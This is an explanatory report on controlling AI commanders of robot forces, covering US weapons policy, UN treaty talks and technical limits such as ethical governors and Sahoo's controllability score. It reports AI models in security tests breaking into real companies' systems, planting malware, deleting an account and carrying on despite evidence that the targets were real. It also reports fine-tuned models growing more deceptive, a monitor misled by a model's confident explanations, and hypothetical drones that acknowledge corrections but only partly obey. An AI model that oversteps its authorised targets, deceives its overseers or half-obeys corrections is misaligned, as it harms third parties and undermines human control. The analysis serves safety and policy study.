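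A single rate of harmful answers can also fail to show which kinds of misconduct have changed. When Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave harmful answers to Betley's questions at identical rates, 68% of the pairs differed substantially in at least one kind of misconduct. Deception increased most consistently. A controller that became more deceptive without becoming more violent could still cause an unintended attack, because officers would rely on its false reports when approving or refusing its proposals.

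### Four break-ins during tests

A model can also do harm because it is wrong about where it is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

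In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | How it described the real systems | What ended the attack |
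|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | A simulated internet, until it recognised a real company | The model stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | The run reached its limit on text |

All four cases caused real harm. Opus 4.7, for example, downloaded records about a company's users and deleted an account. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which put a malicious program into a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the program, and all of them probably belonged to security companies that check new software. Mythos 5 used access from one of these systems to enter a live database.

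Other companies had similar cases. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed an incident of its own. According to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google's model entered three companies' systems.

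### The evidence the models discounted

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results from the run one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that a security check "smells like the REAL internet", but by the next step it had decided the internet was probably simulated.

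The model also became less likely to acknowledge possible real-world effects as it became more committed to its plan. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it decided to upload the malicious program, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the program, that share had fallen close to zero.

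Clearer evidence that the model was on the real internet changed what it wrote more than what it did. When Anthropic edited one point in the record to make this more obvious, the share of replies that mentioned a possibly real target rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of improper actions stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route every time only when it was told directly that the system was on the public internet.

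Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack, because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. When replays included further evidence that the company was real, the model still acted against it in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

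The other two models had run into tasks they could no longer complete. The research model lost its target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that moment with clear permission to end the task without penalty, the model gave up every time. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abort, but the abort command did not work. It then tried to give up seven more times, and also attacked someone else's system.

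### How Anthropic judged the models

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. By September, the company had decided that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed, and it identified two faults in the models. "Biased reasoning" means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and "recklessness" means continuing with a task even when doing so could cause harm.

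It also found that the models kept working on their assigned tasks, did not coordinate with other models and did not try to hide what they had done. Measurements of Mythos 5's internal activity hinted that the model may have registered the internet as real while writing that it was simulated, but Anthropic considered this evidence weak.

Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its products, but it published the full record of the Mythos 5 run so that others could check the analysis. It also agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that it had mistakenly omitted some training on when to stop from the final version of Mythos 5, and that this probably made the model worse.

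Newer models did better, but not well enough to rule out a repeat. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so these rates may not predict what they would do to a real target.

### A controller that mistakes a war for an exercise

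A military controller would learn mostly from exercises and simulations, because real battles are rare and dangerous. This imbalance alone could lead it to mistake a real crisis for an exercise. If a controller has met 999 exercises for every real crisis, and then receives evidence that is 100 times more likely in a real crisis than in an exercise, the odds are still 999 to 100 in favour of an exercise. The chance that the crisis is real is only about 9%, so even a controller that weighed the evidence perfectly would conclude that it was probably in an exercise.

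Attacking would still be wrong. Suppose a simulated strike earns 1 point and a mistaken strike on a neighbour's ship loses 1,000. With a 9% chance that the ship is real, attacking is worth 0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 1,000, or about −89 points on average. Under this scoring, the controller should hold fire unless that chance is below about 0.1%. Mythos 5 did not reason this way. At one point Anthropic asked it for the chance that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

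A controller that mistook a war for an exercise would also be wrong about every target, because the targets are either all simulated or all real.

Training a controller to treat everything as real would not fully solve the problem, because it could then mistake an exercise for a war. If it were shown a simulated missile attack while its machines carried live weapons, it might fire back at a real country. The Claude incidents are not evidence of this opposite error, since none of the models mistook a simulation for reality. Crews can remove the live ammunition before an exercise so that safety does not depend on the controller correctly judging whether the attack is real.

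The case of Opus 4.7 suggests that an AI controller could attack the wrong target even if it knew the war was real. It could correctly identify a foreign warship and still attack it because the ship's name resembled one on the target list. Clear limits on what the controller may attack would help more than further proof that the ship exists.

The timing of an instruction may also matter. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to act only against the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after it had taken three more steps. Commanders who state the limits once, before a long patrol, might therefore have less control than they expect. Anthropic gave these reminders when the model was already close to a harmful action, so the decline might be smaller for limits that a controller has followed from the start.

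The reasoning that misleads a controller could also mislead its supervisors. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's explanations that everything was simulated, and about 50% when Anthropic removed them. Officers who read a confident explanation beside each proposed strike might be persuaded in the same way, so they would have to check it against information that did not come from the controller.

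### Reasons for caution

None of these models controlled a weapon. The fine-tuned models mostly produced text, and a model that writes about killing people has not shown that it would plan an attack or be able to carry one out. Other AI models graded many of the answers, and these graders can misread what they grade. The incidents did involve real actions, but only against computer systems.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores AI models on three conditions for losing control of them: harmful motives, the ability to do harm, and the ability to escape monitoring. The three scores are multiplied, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. Across 13 models, the combined score correlated strongly with failures in simulated tests, though not in real deployments. By this reasoning, a misaligned AI in command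 of a robot army is much less dangerous if its machines cannot attack without separate approval.

The break-ins were also rare. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records in which Claude might have reached the internet and found six runs with a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A later search of 481 million records from many kinds of work found no further cases as serious as the four incidents. But the high rates in the simulated version suggest that the risk depends heavily on the situation, so an average over ordinary tests is a poor guide to the risk when a model has an impossible task and a way out of the test.

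The models' persistence is only partly comparable to a war-like state. For hours, they went far beyond what their testers intended, but they had been told to attack something to complete their task. A controller on a peaceful patrol would have no such instruction, while one ordered to find and destroy a target that had already left the area would be in a much more similar situation.

A configuration error exposed the real systems, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It would not have prevented a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in that case, but the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Isolation is also of limited use for a robot force, because engineers can keep a controller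 away from live weapons during testing but have to connect it before it can do its job.

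## The US weapons directive and the United Nations talks

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, contains the main US rules for deciding whether a controller is ready to be connected to live weapons. It is an internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 a United Nations conference failed to start negotiations on such a treaty.

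### What the directive requires

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted that neither the original 2012 directive nor its 2023 revision defines this phrase. The directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander who chooses the area, the type of target and the hours of an operation may have exercised appropriate judgment even if software then picks each individual target.

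A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and an area that match its commanders' intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a controller may attack missile launchers in a valley until noon, and some launchers drive out of the valley at 11:50. The controller must let them go or get an operator's input before attacking them. If jamming prevents it from reaching an operator, it must let them go. But losing contact does not by itself require the controller to stop, so if the launchers stay in the valley, it may keep attacking until noon even while nobody can reach it.

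Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". They must also show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

These requirements are meant to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which the directive distinguishes from the lowest possible risk. For a robot force, the average number of failures is a poor measure of acceptability because it does not show whether the machines would fail separately or all together. The directive tells developers to minimise the consequences of failures as well as their probability, so reviewers could justifiably treat a shared failure as much worse than scattered faults.

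### Which weapons need senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the development stage and the under secretary for acquisition before the weapon enters use.

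Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, but a general type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as one. The table applies these rules to possible uses of a controller.

| Use of the controller | Senior review needed? |
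|---|---|
| An operator selects a particular flotilla, and the controller decides which drones attack which boats | No |
| The controller attacks any boat of a listed type inside an area | Yes |
| The controller waits for an operator's choice of target, but selects its own targets if it loses contact | Yes |
| The controller shoots down drones that attack its own boats, and an operator can stop it in time | No |
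| The controller jams enemy radars without damaging them | No |

The third row covers the change of operating mode that could let a whole force attack during jamming. A weapon that normally waits for a human still needs the review if it also has an autonomous mode, unless an exemption covers that mode. The 2012 directive also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed machines from selecting new targets after losing contact. The 2023 text omits this explicit rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect.

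The exemption for self-defence is more worrying, because automatic return fire could help start a flash war. It covers weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against "materiel targets" (equipment rather than people), but the directive does not explicitly require the target to be unoccupied. The exemption applies only if an operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a force could launch 500 attacks a minute and its operator needed two minutes to stop it, the department could claim the exemption only if it considered the damage from 1,000 attacks acceptable.

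The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The separate requirements for testing and human judgment would still apply, but the senior officials would not check that developers had met them. A waiver would probably come when commanders were under the most pressure to use the weapon.

The directive also covers only one department. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, or to law enforcement and border control outside armed conflict. A civilian border agency could therefore run a robot force without this review, even though its controller could make the same mistakes as a military one.

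### Whether the 2023 text is still in force

The 2023 directive appears to have still been in force in early December 2026. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) described it as the first major update since 2012, and the department has not announced a successor. But in June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

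In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul, because the push to put AI into weapons had shown that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The disagreement matters because the definition determines who reviews a weapon. The official narrator and the software company gave different accounts of who chose the targets in the Pentagon's January test against simulated tanks. If a human chose them, the weapon was semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If the leader drone did, the weapon would have needed approval before formal development, although an experiment does not count as putting a weapon into use.

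A controller makes it harder to tell whether a human selected the targets. Suppose it shows an operator 50 boats, labels them "hostile flotilla" and asks for one approval. An operator who approves has formally selected a specific target group, but the controller decided which boats belonged to it, and the operator may have no other information about them. An updated definition could require the operator to have some independent basis for the choice.

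### Reviewing a controller of 10,000 machines

The directive applies to each "weapon system". It takes that term from the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines it as one or more weapons together with the equipment needed to use them. If the Pentagon wanted one AI to command 10,000 armed drones, boats and ground vehicles of eight types, reviewers should, under that definition, examine the AI and its machines as a single system.

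However, the military could buy the drones and the controller separately, the drones as remotely piloted weapons, which need no senior review, and the controller as planning software, which is not a weapon. They become an autonomous weapon only when somebody connects them and lets the controller choose targets. The directive covers this case, because an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one needs the full review, and commanders must not make such a change without approval. The safeguard fails if nobody recognises that connecting two existing products has created a new weapon.

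Reviewers would also have to decide which combinations of machines to examine. Eight types can make 255 mixes, even without varying the number of each. Testing every mix would be impractical, but a controller that works well with drones alone might behave differently when it can also use armed boats.

The directive also leaves a gap over the size of the force. A system that officials have already approved needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, but the list does not include the number of machines. A service could therefore win approval for a controller of 50 drones, later connect 10,000, and argue that nothing on the list had changed. Reviewers could prevent this by approving the controller only up to a stated number of machines.

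### What happens after a software update

After an update, testers must confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. They also check whether it has added "operating states", such as searching, waiting for approval or attacking, or changed how the system moves between them. If an update let a controller go straight from searching to attacking, testers might have to repeat the operational tests on the whole system.

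The other check is a new senior review, required only when changes are substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The directive sets no numerical threshold. The military service that owns the weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, and can ask a working group whether a review is needed. The updated system is compared with the one officials approved, so someone has to keep track of the combined changes, because 52 small weekly updates could together require a review even if none of them would alone.

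These checks suit conventional software better than a retrained AI model. Retraining could make the controller quicker to classify fishing boats as hostile while leaving every operating state in place. Some misaligned language models gave harmful answers only when a particular cue appeared, so a retrained controller might pass its standard tests despite such a change. The directive requires monitoring after the weapon enters service, which could detect the change, though perhaps only after an attack.

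The requirement for rapid reprogramming also creates a risk, because engineers who can correct all 10,000 machines in an hour can send them all a faulty update just as quickly. Updating 100 machines first would limit the damage if the fault appeared before the rest received the update. If the update went to the controller itself, engineers could get the same protection only by running the old and new versions on separate parts of the force.

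The directive hardly addresses war-like behaviour that stops short of an engagement, because its rules are mostly about engagements. For example, a controller could mass armed boats off a neighbour's harbour without engaging anyone. Reviewers could ask how a controller moves its machines in peacetime, but the list of matters they must verify does not specifically require them to.

### Human judgment and human control

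Campaigners for a treaty usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 began promoting in 2013. It means that people must understand a weapon well enough, and be able to direct it closely enough, to be responsible for each use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still used the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement it released during the November conference.

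The choice between the words "judgment" and "control" can lead to different results. A commander who sends out 10,000 machines at dawn with carefully written orders has used judgment, even if nobody can contact the machines until dusk. It is much harder to say that the commander controls what they do at noon. The US directive uses "judgment", while the UN draft combined the two in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

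In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepted either the campaigners' phrase or the UN's, on the grounds that how a text describes control matters more than which term it uses. A useful description for a robot force would specify how many machines one person may supervise, what that person must know and how quickly the force must stop when ordered. Without these details, a government could claim to meet either standard by assigning one officer to watch a screen.

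### The draft at the United Nations

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that by September 2026 more than 70 states considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

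One part of the draft described the weapons it covered, and another restated existing humanitarian law, which already forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. The duties on human judgment and control were in a part written specifically for autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1* explains that the chair moved those duties out of the part on existing law, which made it clearer that they were specific to these weapons.

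Another part of the December 2025 version, covering the whole life of a weapon, called on states to check a weapon's legality while developing or buying it, and to review later changes that significantly affect how it identifies, selects and attacks targets (CCW GGE, 2025). This is similar to the US rule on updates, and "significantly" is as open to interpretation as the US rule's "substantial".

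Human Rights Watch objected that the draft required human control but did not explicitly ban weapons that inherently lack it. It also objected that the chair had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for it. The choices of a controller built on a language model can change with the wording of an order. Under the deleted requirement, an army would have had to show that its officers could predict what such a controller would do.

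On 5 September 2026 the 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to an AFP story in New Vision, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report from the talks understated the progress made but was still enough to begin negotiations.

### What the November conference decided

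States disagreed sharply when the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate binding rules within a year. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The US proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), and Israel was also reluctant to accept binding rules.

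China has taken a different position from both camps. In 2022, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but not acceptable ones. It defined unacceptable weapons narrowly, as lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate, impossible to switch off once started and able to evolve by learning. If a weapon had to have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover a controller with a working off switch.

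Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all three words. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

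The final decision gives states until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. The instrument may be binding, optional or a mixture, and Russia or the US could still block it. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it fell short of the binding agreement the UN secretary-general had wanted that year.

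The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had disappointed them. The US, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them could influence what companies sell and what other armies buy, but it would not bind the countries most able to build a large robot force.

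### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on the rest. In August 2026, it published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain (ICRC, 2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it has proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of operation, and on use where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

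The limit on scale is the most relevant to a robot force. The US directive mentions time and area, but a controller could stay within limits on both and still launch 10,000 attacks in an hour. If the limit were 50 attacks without a new human decision, a shared failure could cause no more than 50 wrong attacks before somebody had to approve more. The limit would prevent further wrong attacks only if that person had noticed the failure.

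The ban on targeting people would rule out the machines in Turchin's extinction scenario, which must be able to find and kill humans in general. The ban would not prevent a controller from starting a war, because an attack on a crewed warship targets the ship, even though it kills people aboard.

The ICRC's case is partly moral. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that nobody should leave life-and-death decisions to an algorithm, even if the technology improves. She also argued that a commander remains accountable for the use of force and that a machine cannot be held accountable. Someone who rejects the moral argument could still accept the limits on scale and duration, because the case for those limits requires only that software sometimes fails.

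### The case against a treaty

The US and Russia argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. It already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that no law covers autonomous weapons. But humanitarian law mainly governs how people fight, and it contains little about how a government should supervise an AI controller in peacetime to keep it from starting the fighting.

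The difficulty of verification is a stronger objection, as it is for a battlefield circuit breaker. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval and one that attacks alone may be identical except for their software, which a government could change after an inspection. Countries that followed the rules would then be at a disadvantage against those that cheated. Limits on an army's size are somewhat easier to check, because 10,000 armed machines need factories, storage and bases. Inspectors would still struggle to tell how many of the machines shared one controller.

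A badly written ban could also remove useful defences, such as the automatic systems that protect ships and bases from missiles. The treaty proposed by the ICRC would restrict such systems without banning them, so this objection applies much more to a total ban.

Some groups will build autonomous weapons whatever the treaty contains. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or make some of these weapons. She was arguing for urgent rules, but her point also suggests that rules between governments would not be enough. This problem matters less for a force of 10,000 coordinated machines, because few groups other than states could buy, maintain and command one.

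A treaty would probably do little to stop a government determined to cheat. Its main benefit for this scenario would be to make careful governments, which can also make mistakes, set limits before an accident. They could adopt most of the same limits without a treaty, but each would have to overcome its own generals' fear of falling behind.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict how armies use their models. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but in early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also said such weapons might become critical to national defence, and he did not oppose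 them in principle.

Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Their worry was practical, since if a whole force depended on one company's model, a wartime dispute over the company's terms could affect every machine. Anthropic's reply on reliability is also practical, because a company that has tested its model for months may know more about the model's faults than the army that buys it.

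On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. Neither provisional ruling settled whether a company can hold the military to such limits.

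OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon during the same dispute. Its published terms prohibit its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. How much this prohibits depends on Directive 3000.09, which does not require a human to approve each attack. OpenAI also restricted its models to the cloud, which makes it difficult to run them inside a drone that has lost contact. A controller in a command post could still use the cloud as long as its connection held.

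A company's limits apply only to its own models. The Pentagon can choose a supplier with fewer restrictions, or use a model whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Anthropic's refusal could therefore keep Claude out of a fully autonomous controller without preventing the military from building one.

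## Technical limits on a robot force and its controller

If a law or an order limits a robot force to 50 attacks per human decision, the force needs a technical means of stopping the 51st. Engineers could build that check into each machine, run separate software that monitors the controller, or require several controllers to agree before any machine attacks. These measures protect against different failures, and armies have tried only the simplest of them on real forces.

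### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thinks machines could one day fight more humanely than soldiers, designed an "ethical governor" that checks each attack against coded rules. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a component that engineers can add between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits.

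An attack has to meet four conditions:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. The attack breaks no prohibition in the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement.
3. The rules of engagement require an attack. If they do not, the robot holds fire even though nothing forbids it to shoot.
4. The robot can attack in a way that keeps harm to civilians in proportion to the target's military importance. The governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the least harmful option that would still work.

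Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an approved attack zone, and the governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor's rules allowed some civilian deaths, so it approved bombing the convoy from a position that would spare both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

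The third condition is the most useful against a war-like state. If a controller decided on its own to attack a neighbour in peacetime, no rule would require the attack, so the governor in every machine would block it. This works only if the controller cannot write the rules. Arkin's design requires two-key permission to change the stored laws of war, but the obligations to attack come from the rules of engagement, which change from mission to mission. An army would have to protect the rules of engagement just as carefully.

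People can overrule the governor. According to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, an operator can always tell the robot not to fire, but it takes two people to make it fire after the governor refuses, and military lawyers receive a message about the override.

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the main objection, that a robot has to classify a situation correctly before any rule can help. For example, it has to recognize when a civilian has joined the fighting and become a lawful target. Arkin and colleagues accept that the governor depends on accurate target recognition, and that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected robots to overtake people eventually because of better sensors and faster processing. But in 2003 the Patriot software labelled a British Tornado jet as a missile heading for the battery. A governor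 given the same label would probably have approved the shot, because soldiers may lawfully defend themselves against a missile.

Governors also judge only single actions or short plans, as *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out. The paper proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. Without that total, a governor could approve a hundred attacks that are each lawful but together turn a skirmish into a war. The governor also would not stop a controller from massing armed boats off a harbour, because it checks only lethal actions.

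### Expiry times, area limits and deactivation

Simpler limits do not require a machine to understand its situation, since it needs only a clock to obey a time limit and its position to stay within an area. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, groups such measures into controls on the weapon, controls on where people use it, and human supervision.

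The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that a 1907 treaty required certain naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. The ICRC wants a similar rule for autonomous weapons. If people cannot supervise a weapon and switch it off in time, it should destroy or disable itself, and a backup should deactivate it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

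It is hard to decide what a machine should do when the enemy jams its communications. If it stops attacking at once, anyone with a strong enough jammer can disarm the whole force, but if it carries on, nobody can call it back. Turchin expected better jamming to push armies towards more autonomous drones, which makes it more likely that machines will carry on attacking when jammed.

A permission to attack that expires some time after the last contact is a compromise between limiting wrong attacks and withstanding jamming. If a force can make 20 attacks a minute and its permission lasts ten minutes, a faulty force could make 200 wrong attacks that nobody could stop, and an enemy who jammed it for longer than ten minutes would stop it from attacking. With a one-hour permission, the enemy would have to keep jamming for an hour, but the number of wrong attacks could reach 1,200.

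Commanders can reduce this trade-off by setting permissions to expire at different times. Permission to attack ships might end within minutes, while permission to shoot down incoming missiles, which is less likely to start a war, might last the whole mission.

Capping the number of attacks is difficult. A one-way drone can attack only once anyway, so with a cap in each drone, 10,000 drones could still make 10,000 attacks. A cap on the whole force needs a shared count, which the machines cannot keep while the enemy is jamming them. Commanders could avoid this problem by giving out permissions before launch. If they arm only 50 of 1,000 drones and arming the rest requires a new human decision, the force cannot exceed 50 attacks without that decision, even when no machine can contact another. However, the 50 armed drones may be in the wrong place, or the enemy may shoot them down before they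 attack.

Area limits have an advantage over the governor because they also restrict preparation. A boat that cannot cross a certain line cannot gather with others off a neighbour's harbour. But the limit depends on the boat's navigation system having the correct position. The ICRC warns that enemies may hack or spoof autonomous weapons, and false satellite signals could make a boat's position appear to be on the right side of the line after it had crossed.

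All these limits fail if the controller can change them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends hardware that makes autonomous systems depend on cryptographic authorisation. In an armed drone, a chip could keep the weapon locked until it received a digital signature that only authorised officers could produce. The controller could still choose a target and send the drone towards it, but could not arm the weapon.

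### Sahoo's six failures

Commanders cannot tell from fixed limits whether they are losing control. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes continuously measuring how much control they have over military AI agents. These agents are built on language models and can interpret orders, make plans and act over long periods. The framework covers six ways people can lose control of them, and the examples in the table apply these to a robot force.

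| Failure | Example | What the framework measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The controller takes "hold the line" as permission to attack anyone who crosses it | How closely its reading of orders matches what operators meant |
| Correction absorption | An operator tells it to leave a ship alone, and it agrees but moves only a few drones away | How much its behaviour changes, compared with the change the operator wanted |
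| Belief resistance | It keeps treating a ferry as a warship after the operator has corrected it | The largest gap between its confidence and the operator's on any important question |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small steps, each with permission, add up to something nobody can undo | How much of its allowance for irreversible actions is left |
| State divergence | The operator gives orders based on an hour-old picture of the force | The time since the operator last confirmed an update |
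| Cascade severance | One hacked drone behaves oddly, the others become defensive, and they all stop accepting corrections | The share of machines that respond correctly and follow their orders |

The second measure tracks corrigibility during a mission, because an agent that accepted corrections in testing may stop accepting them after hours of working with false data.

The limit on irreversible actions applies to a running total. Each action adds between 0, for something like reading a database, and 1, for authorising a weapon release. The commander sets a cap, and when the total reaches it, the agent must stop and ask a human for a new authorisation. Unlike Arkin's governor, this limit also counts actions that hurt nobody, so moving boats towards a border could add to the total and bring in a human before any shooting.

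### A score set by the weakest measure

Sahoo converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full control, and uses the lowest as the overall score. An average could hide a serious problem. If operators' corrections had almost no effect and scored 0.1, while the other five measures scored 1, the average would still be 0.85, but Sahoo's score would be 0.1.

The score decides how much the agents may do:

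- Above 0.8, they continue normally.
- From 0.6 to 0.8, they continue, but people check on them more often.
- From 0.4 to 0.6, they may take only reversible actions.
- From 0.2 to 0.4, they may only protect themselves and hold position, and each action needs explicit authorisation.
- Below 0.2, they go into a safe state, such as returning to base or powering down.

Separate software enforces these levels by removing the agent's tools, so the agent cannot reason its way around a restriction. The system also sends occasional small test commands to check that the agents still respond.

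Using the lowest measure means that one bad reading is enough to restrict a healthy force. If each of the six measures had an independent 2% chance of a false low reading in a given hour, at least one would occur in about 11% of hours.

The measure for groups has a different weakness in a very large force. It is a fraction, so if two of eight drones stop responding, it falls to 0.75 and people start watching more closely. If 1,000 of 10,000 machines stop responding, it is still 0.9, which counts as normal. Sahoo lists large formations among the framework's unsolved problems. Because a thousand machines could start a war, a force of that size would also need an alarm based on the number out of control.

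### The eight-drone example

Sahoo follows the score through an imaginary mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a disputed river crossing. The example illustrates how the parts fit together but is not a test.

The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept it, the gap between their beliefs and the commander's widens, and the score falls to 0.64. At 28 minutes, the commander tells all the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. The score drops to 0.58, and all eight drones lose permission for irreversible actions.

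The commander then resets the disobedient drone's beliefs about the target and makes it rebuild them from trusted sources. The system also flags the false data source for the whole group. The score rises to 0.71 at 33 minutes and 0.86 at 45, so the drones return to normal without abandoning the mission.

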